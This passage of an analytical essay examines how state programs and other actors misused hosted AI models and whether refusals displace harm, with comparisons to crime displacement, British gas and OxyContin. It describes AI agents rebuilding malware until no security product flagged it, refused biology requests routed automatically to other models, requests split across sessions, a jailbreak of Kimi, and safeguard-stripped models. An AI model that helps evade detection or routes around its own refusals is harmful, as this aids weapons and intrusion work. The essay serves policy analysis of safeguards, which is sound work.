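The operators used AI at every stage. Automated workflows researched and registered web addresses, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The operators' main method was to start a sign-in on their own device and persuade the victim to approve it through the cloud service's genuine login process. They took email from at least eight organizations this way, including a national prosecutor's office.

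They also broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to their own servers, which showed fake prompts designed to install malware. By combining hotel records with data from the guests' devices, they could identify Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. The operators also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days working out its design, parts and suppliers.

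Most worryingly, the operation used AI agents to maintain its malware. Normally, once security products recognize a tool, someone has to build another. Here, the agents monitored whether security products had detected the malware. When one had, they rewrote and rebuilt the program until nothing flagged it, then placed the new version on disposable servers. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions and choose targets. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers could now get around detections faster than defenders can write them.

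Russian intelligence can pay programmers and could run a free model. It still chose a commercial coding assistant from Anthropic, an American company that could read the work. Anthropic does not report that Claude refused any of the requests. Some tasks, such as registering web addresses or sorting mail, would look ordinary one request at a time. Better safeguards might have stopped Claude from rebuilding malware to evade detection, since that would look suspicious even in a single request.

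### Five biology cases

Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. These are harder to judge, because the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

The case with a military link began in May 2026, when a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. The application described civilian researchers, but the work would take place at a military research institute. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

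Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit research papers from the same project, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the work had gone beyond a proposal. The papers described the changes to the virus mostly as losses of function. That wording might have hidden the purpose of the work or accurately described the experiments.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The plan included adding mutations associated with airborne spread and testing them in animals. Anthropic thinks the group probably had physical samples of such viruses. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these gave limited help, mainly with data analysis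 and study design.

The third case involved a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. Anthropic's filters allowed it because the research aimed to weaken the virus. But knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system would also help someone who wants to preserve or strengthen them.

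The last two cases concerned toxins that cannot spread from person to person. One researcher in a state-supported program cataloged venom molecules and built software to optimize them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs. The catalog also included molecules that cause paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. Anthropic's filters hardly interfered with either project, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

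Anthropic points out that scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, believed they were doing basic or defensive science. This is a fair reason for caution, but it also means an innocent laboratory and a disguised weapons program could look the same in a chat log. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of use linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* and Singh's (2026) *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* summarize the cases but do not independently confirm them.

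The bird flu case is the best evidence that safeguards can hinder a well-equipped laboratory, because they kept the researcher on weak models. But the best free models of May 2026 were probably more capable than Haiku 4.5, and the researcher could have run one without a filter. Perhaps the researcher didn't know this or preferred a familiar product. So even an expert may stay with a hosted model after being refused, though nobody should count on it.

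### Free models in military work

The first well-documented case of Chinese military-linked work on a free Western model dates from 2024. In a paper published that June, six researchers from three institutions, two of which are part of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, described a tool named ChatBIT. They had built it on the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to process intelligence and inform operational decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2024).

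Meta rejected the claim about military use, Mobile World Live reports. Its rules for Llama 3 prohibit this, but RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that they are hard to enforce once people can modify the model. ChatBIT was a research project based on a fairly weak model, and the paper does not prove that the PLA ever deployed it. But it shows that military researchers were willing to start from an American model when they could have waited for a Chinese one.

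By 2025 the PLA had good Chinese models to choose from. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that year indicating the use of DeepSeek and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that contained explicit requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's buyers, like hobbyists, seem to favor whichever free model is best known.

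The Decoder's summary of *Reuters* reporting lists robot dogs, drone swarms that recognize targets by themselves and real-time combat analysis among the planned uses. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that in March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province sought a training system for cyber operations that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". But a tender shows what a buyer wants, and the supplier may never deliver it. BusinessWorld notes that Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

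Anthropic's report contains newer evidence. The researcher who built the air defense software in 2026 ran another model, which Anthropic doesn't name, on an internal network alongside Claude and connected the software to that model. Anthropic also found a user it thinks is probably affiliated with the PLA loading surveillance video into Moonshot's Kimi. The video followed one person across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and the user wanted to know whether that person was behaving abnormally.

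In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that used a free AI model. It linked the malware, named LameHug, with moderate confidence to APT28, a group run by Russian military intelligence. On a victim's computer, LameHug sent written requests to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder and ran the commands that came back. It reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, since a model with 32 billion parameters is too large to hide on an ordinary computer.

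That arrangement gave defenders something to shut off. PromptSpy, an Android program that Google does not attribute to a state, uses Gemini to operate a victim's phone. It has the same weakness, and Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the resources behind it. PromptSpy's makers had prepared for such a response by making the Gemini access keys remotely replaceable.

### Why one program uses several models

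A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to engineer Lakana 360, a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The system can write an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant check removed from that feature. The finished product runs entirely on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped further engineering help but did not affect the deployed system.

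Building such a system takes difficult programming, so the consultant used a leading hosted model. Summarizing call records is easier, and the service was unlikely to want to send them to an American company. A free model on its own computers was probably good enough, and nobody else could switch it off. The same reasoning applies to weapons, because a drone can't reach a hosted model when the enemy has jammed its radio link. A Russian team that Anthropic judged to be freelancers planned to put a small language model on each drone in a swarm to control whether it attacked, observed or returned to base.

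However, state programs sometimes choose convenience over secrecy. GTG-20006 ran a live intelligence operation through Claude, and one user told Claude they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

There is little public evidence that states keep their most sensitive work on models they trained themselves. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, cites a December 2024 patent application in which a Chinese state-owned defense institute proposed training a military model on data from spies, intercepted signals and satellites. This was only a proposal, and the institute could have started from a free model. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, which carries a Reuters review, describes PLA-linked researchers using distillation to make small specialized models that run locally. These are only partly the military's own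 models, since much of their ability comes from the American models they were distilled from. States may also have secret models trained from scratch, which would be the least likely to appear in a patent or a threat report.

A program with all these options can get around a refusal by rewording the request, dividing it into harmless-looking pieces, sending it to a free model or giving it to a human expert. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less effective when the developer split the work across smaller sessions. A refusal can still waste time or force someone onto a weaker model. These setbacks matter more to a provincial police office than to a national laboratory.

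A safer American free model would not change these choices much. Four of the five best open-weight models in August 2026 were Chinese, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. A Chinese program already has good free models that no foreign government can restrict. If an American one became clearly better, the PLA's researchers could remove its safeguards and adapt it, as they adapted Llama. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Reuters that he did not see how anyone could keep China out, according to Profit.

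### What defenders lose when users move to free models

A provider can learn a great deal from a state operator who uses a hosted model. Anthropic saw GTG-20006's targets, tools and stolen material, and shared what it learned with authorities and other companies. In the toxin case, it read progress reports from a national research program that a user had typed into its chatbot. The reports' author was trying to hide what the toxins were. Few foreign intelligence services could easily get such documents.

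Banning the operator achieves less than discovering the program. The platform in the chikungunya case returned within days, and the Malian system kept running. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline. Losing Claude would probably slow these programs down, but the more lasting benefit is that people outside them now know about them.

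Anthropic learned of the PLA-affiliated Kimi user only because Moonshot was secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude as part of its distillation campaign. DeepSeek also forwarded requests from a technician working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Defense Ministry, which exposed the password to a government database. If these users had run the free weights of Kimi or DeepSeek on their own servers, no company would have seen their requests. Moonshot and DeepSeek can also monitor their hosted services, but they are unlikely to warn a foreign government about the Chinese military.

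Companies that host models also can't see everything their users do. Resellers mix many customers' requests together, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations. The chikungunya platform took advantage of both.

The earlier calculation used *e* for the share of harm that safeguards prevent among people who keep the default. For a hosted model, monitoring adds to that share. If refusals prevent a share *r* of the harm and monitoring prevents a share *d* of what remains, then:

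e = r + (1 − r)·d

Suppose, for illustration, that a hosted model's refusals prevent 5 percent of a state program's harm and monitoring prevents 20 percent of the rest, for a total of 24 percent. If the program moves to an open-weight model that refuses the same requests, the monitoring is lost and the total falls to 5 percent. The open model's refusals would have to be nearly five times as effective to make up the difference, and the program could remove them.

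The crowding-out strategy has this drawback however safe the free model is when it is released. A free model good enough to win users from less safe models will also take them from Claude and Gemini, as Revolut's engineers showed. State operators have an extra reason to switch. They now put up with resellers, false identities and the risk of exposure because the hosted models are better, and they can stop doing so once a free model is about as good.

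How much defenders would lose depends on the kind of harm. Hacking leaves traces with the victim. Google found the AI-written padding by examining the malware, and Microsoft described GTG-20006's attack on hotel Wi-Fi in July, before Anthropic published its report. A laboratory altering a virus, or a ministry building a surveillance system, may leave no trace until it is too late to prevent the harm. For those programs, a conversation with a hosted model could be one of the few early warnings. A developer who wants to give away a safe default could preserve the chance of that warning by offering it as a free hosted service and keeping the weights private.

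## When a model refuses, do users give up or go elsewhere?

A refusal lowers risk only if the person does less harm afterwards. Some people give up, some reword the request, and others take it elsewhere. Criminologists call the last response "displacement", meaning a switch to another tool, method or supplier when the first no longer works.

How much a refusal achieves depends on two numbers. Let *s* be the share of people who switch to a substitute after a refusal. Let *m* be the harm they do with the substitute, as a multiple of the harm they would have done with the original model. The refusal then prevents this share of the harm:

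prevented = 1 − s·m

A refusal prevents half of the harm if half of the people switch to an equally good substitute, or if everyone switches to one that is half as useful. It prevents none if half switch to a substitute that makes them twice as harmful. Nobody appears to have measured either the share of people who switch (s) or the relative harm they do with the substitute (m) for AI, though researchers in other fields have come close to measuring the product, s·m.

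### What people did after a refusal

The platform that served the chikungunya researchers switched between models automatically. Anthropic reports that the platform's developers added the fallback to a competitor's model because they saw academic scientists as customers sensitive to refusals. After Anthropic banned the developers' accounts in May 2026, they began sending biology questions directly to more permissive models. They also wrote a pre-release test that submitted prompts Claude normally rejects and failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described the job as reducing excessive refusals.

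The scientists didn't have to do anything to switch models, and may not have known which one had answered. So *s* was close to 1 for requests that Claude would have refused. Anthropic doesn't name the other models or say how well they answered, so *m* is unknown.

The bird flu researcher also carried on, but with two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave only limited help. If that is right, the refusals reduced the harm because the substitutes were weak, even though the researcher didn't give up. But Anthropic can see only activity on its own service, and the researcher may have used other models.

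Some people stay with the model that refused them and change the request. The group in northern Yemen writing missile guidance software hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. Working around refusals can take more effort than switching models. CBS News reports that the security firm Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and getting it to create an even less restricted assistant, whereas downloading a model with its safeguards already removed doesn't require that work.

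Defenders also switch models after a refusal, as Hugging Face did while investigating a security incident in July 2026. It wanted AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands and malicious code, but Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

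Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. But it advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before an attack. When a model refuses one company, others may therefore prepare a substitute even if they have never been refused themselves.

A hosted provider could keep some of these users by checking who they are. Anthropic has concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. A similar program for security work might have kept Hugging Face from leaving if the company had enrolled before the attack.

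We can't infer from these cases how common switching is. The people in them had strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable. Someone who asks one alarming question, gets a refusal and drops the subject would not appear in such a report.

### How strong are defaults?

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 observations in total, to measure how much more often people accept an option when it is preselected. In each dataset, one group had to opt in to something and another had to opt out of it. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points on average where people made a yes-or-no choice.

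The results varied widely. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the datasets, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

White also describes an earlier experiment on organ donation, in which 79 percent of people agreed to donate when they had to choose without a default, but only 42 percent did when the default was not to donate. The default therefore stopped nearly half of the people who would apparently have agreed if asked to choose.

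That is encouraging for the crowding-out strategy, but people in such experiments were making decisions about organ donation, retirement savings or insurance, and few of them badly wanted the other option. More than half of the observations that Jachimowicz and colleagues combined came from one study of green electricity contracts in Germany. An attacker has a stronger reason to switch, because a model that refuses gives no help, while someone on the wrong electricity contract still gets electricity.

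Jachimowicz and colleagues suspected that defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences, but the studies hadn't measured how strong those preferences were. The average effect can't show this either, because it would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points if one person in a hundred ignored the default completely. A default could therefore work very well on the public as a whole even if it had no effect on the dangerous people.

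Defaults also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A startup might well take a leading developer's free model as a recommendation. Weidmann, who wrote Heretic because he objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, presumably would not. The effort needed to opt out made no measurable difference, but the studies rarely varied it, so they don't show how many people would stay with a safe model to avoid the trouble of installing another.

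### Do blocked criminals commit other crimes?

Criminologists have studied people who are more determined to get around obstacles. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent a crime by making it harder or riskier to commit. The review found displacement, in which crime moves elsewhere or changes form, in 26 percent of its checks. It found the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls beyond the project's target, in 27 percent.

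These percentages are shares of checks, so the 26 percent figure doesn't mean that 26 percent of the offenders moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each check showed evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. A check could count as displacement whether a few offenders had moved or most had.

The size of the displacement matters more. In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime that moved to nearby areas with the crime the project prevented. On average, less crime moved than was prevented, so the projects still did some good. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reached a similar conclusion about policing, calling displacement "far from inevitable".

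But most of this evidence concerns places, while a person who switches models changes tools. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the results by what the offenders changed:

| What changed | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
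| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Excluding the checks on places, displacement appears in 28 percent of the remaining checks and diffusion in 17 percent. Switching models most closely resembles a change of method, which accounts for only 49 checks. In those, displacement was no more common than in the other checks, though it was about twice as common as diffusion. The center also warns that some displacement can't be detected, such as when offenders turn to internet fraud. A move to a private copy of a model would be at least as hard to detect.

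The center's explanation of which offenders move is more useful for AI than the averages. Career criminals and people with addictions are more likely to move than opportunists. Offenders also prefer places and methods they already know, and they need a suitable alternative nearby. For example, after the police closed streets and cracked down on a prostitution market in London, few of the women moved elsewhere. Many had sold sex only because it was easy money, and they stopped.

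The center also argues that closing a shop known for selling alcohol to minors won't simply send teenagers to the next one. Most shops refuse minors, and the teenagers may not know which ones don't. A safe default would work the same way if nearly every model refused and the exceptions were hard to find. But people can now find thousands of models that don't refuse by searching Hugging Face for one word.

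Diffusion might still help a little. It happens partly because offenders don't know how far the new risk extends. Someone whom ChatGPT refuses may assume that every other chatbot will too, or worry that the company has alerted the police, and might give up even though an unrestricted model is available.

### When British gas became safer

Some of the strongest evidence that blocking a method can work comes from suicides in England and Wales. In 1963, 40 percent of suicides were by domestic gas, which contained carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide, and by 1975 suicides by gas had almost disappeared. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that total suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693 over the same period, while they rose in most other European countries.

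These figures allow a rough estimate of displacement. Gas accounted for 40 percent of the 5,714 suicides, or about 2,290 deaths. If all of those had disappeared and other suicides had stayed constant, the 1975 total would have been about 3,430. The actual total was about 265 higher, so deaths by other methods replaced about 12 percent of the gas deaths (s·m was about 0.12 in the terms used above). The true figure would be higher if other suicides would have fallen anyway, and lower if they would have risen as they did elsewhere in Europe.

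Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell markedly among men and women of all ages at the same time as the gas's carbon monoxide content fell. The decline was therefore not limited to one unusual group.

The evidence from other countries is less clear. Total suicides fell less in Scotland and the Netherlands after the gas became safer. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew suggested that a general rise in suicide had hidden the benefit there, but they could not rule out that people had switched methods.

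After Britain switched to less toxic household gas, Clarke and Mayhew inferred that people were more likely to attempt suicide when they had a method they found neither too difficult nor repugnant. The switch covered the whole public supply, so nobody could go back to the old gas. A lone attacker acting on a sudden grievance might similarly give up when a model refuses, since even a short delay could outlast the impulse. An attacker who plans for months has time to find another model.

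### When OxyContin became harder to misuse

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that contains a large dose of the opioid oxycodone and releases it over about 12 hours. Many people who misused it crushed the pills to get the full dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the old pills and replaced them with a version that became gummy when crushed. The price stayed about the same.

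Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, tested for the month when trends in drug use and deaths changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. The heroin death rate quadrupled over the next four years. None of the seven other prescription opioids tracked by the US government showed a similar downturn around August 2010, so a general change in opioid use is an unlikely explanation.

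Evans and colleagues then sorted the states into four groups by whether heroin deaths and oxycodone use were above or below the median before the change. Heroin deaths increased in every group, but they increased most in the states that were above the median on both. People there had more reason to look for a substitute and could find one more easily.

Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall. Each opioid death that the new pill prevented was offset by an additional heroin death, so s·m was about 1. Even so, some users may have given up opioids while those who switched to heroin died more often, because heroin can be more dangerous than a pill of known strength.

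Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, used another method and reached much the same conclusion. They compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010, and found that heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been highest. They found less evidence that total opioid deaths had fallen more in those states. Both studies rely on differences between American states in the same years, so they are not fully independent.

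OxyContin is the closest of these comparisons to a safe open-weight model. Purdue made a popular product harder to tamper with, as developers hope to do by filtering training data. People misused the new pill less, but a cheap alternative was already on sale, and total deaths stayed about as high. Purdue at least stopped supplying the old version, whereas a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

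These results are short-term. A safer pill might eventually save lives by keeping people from starting, and a safe default might likewise keep some people from learning what a less restricted model could do. Alpert told the American Economic Association that disrupting the supply of one drug may not be enough, and that treating the demand for drugs could be more effective. Throughline plans to try a similar approach to violence, with a service for chatbot users who show signs of radicalization.

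Researchers could study refusals the way Evans and colleagues studied the new pill. When a developer tightens a popular hosted model on a known date, they could check whether downloads of stripped models start rising that month. A larger rise in countries where more people used the hosted model would be good evidence of displacement. Download counts are unreliable measures of use, but a sudden change in them would still be informative.

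### When does blocking one option work?

The evidence from these fields suggests three conditions under which blocking one option reduces harm:

1. The person's motivation is weak or temporary.
2. The substitutes are expensive, inferior or unfamiliar.
3. Nobody has organized the supply of a substitute.

The change to British gas nearly met all three conditions. The new OxyContin pill met none of them for people with an addiction, who could buy cheap heroin from established dealers. This table applies the conditions to the six kinds of actor. No one has measured how these actors respond to refusals, so the entries are judgments based on their behavior so far.

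| Actor | Motivation to get past a refusal | Substitutes | Supplier | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Usually weak | Good enough for most private uses | Model catalogs and repackagers | Many drop the request, but frustrated users switch |
| Startups | Weak, unless refusals hurt the product | Good, with some work to switch | Developers and hosting companies | Most stay while the model remains useful |
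| Criminals | Weak for casual offenders, strong for professionals | Good for simple fraud, worse for advanced hacking | Underground sellers and resellers | Some casual offenders stop, and professionals switch |
| Terrorist groups | Strong and lasting | Private, but often weaker | Supporters who share advice and accounts | Reword, switch or return to familiar weapons |
| Lone attackers | Anything from a passing impulse to a long-held plan | Good enough for simple advice | The same catalogs hobbyists use | Impulsive attackers may stop, and planners may switch |
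| State programs | Strong, with staff and money | Weaker than the best hosted models | Resellers, relay platforms and domestic developers | Switch, sometimes to a weaker model |

Every actor has some kind of supplier, which weakens the strategy. A supplier also makes the first condition matter less, because even a weakly motivated person can switch if it takes one command. Removing stripped models from catalogs would therefore hold back hobbyists and impulsive attackers the most.

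Lone attackers are the hardest users to predict. In the known cases they mostly used ChatGPT, so they had evidently not searched very hard for an unrestricted model. But we can't tell from these cases what they would have done if ChatGPT had refused everything they asked. They might have given up, lied about their purpose or spent ten minutes searching for another model.

### Where the comparisons break down

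Many people switched from OxyContin to heroin, even though it was a different drug with different risks. By contrast, a model stripped of its safeguards is a copy of the one that refused. It is free to download, and Hossain and colleagues' tests showed that it can be nearly as good as the original.

A stripped model is also familiar. Offenders' preference for what they know normally limits displacement, since burglars tend to stay near areas they know and learning a new method of crime takes time. But someone who moves from Alibaba's Qwen to a version stripped of its refusals can keep the same software and ask questions the same way, so that preference does little to prevent the switch.

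People can also keep using their default model and take only the refused step elsewhere, as the relay platform did with sensitive biology questions. Counting where most of their requests go would miss this switch, so researchers studying displacement have to follow each task.

In other respects, these comparisons are too pessimistic. Heroin gave people the effect they wanted, but a model gives an attacker only advice or code, which the attacker still has to act on. Someone who can't get help making a virus might attack with a knife instead. This is still displacement, and people might die, but *m* would be tiny compared with the harm from an epidemic.

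A stripped copy is also nearly free only for someone whose computer can run it. Most individuals can't run the largest models, so when the default is one of those, their substitute is a smaller, weaker model or a paid service such as Abliteration AI's, which can still close a customer's account.
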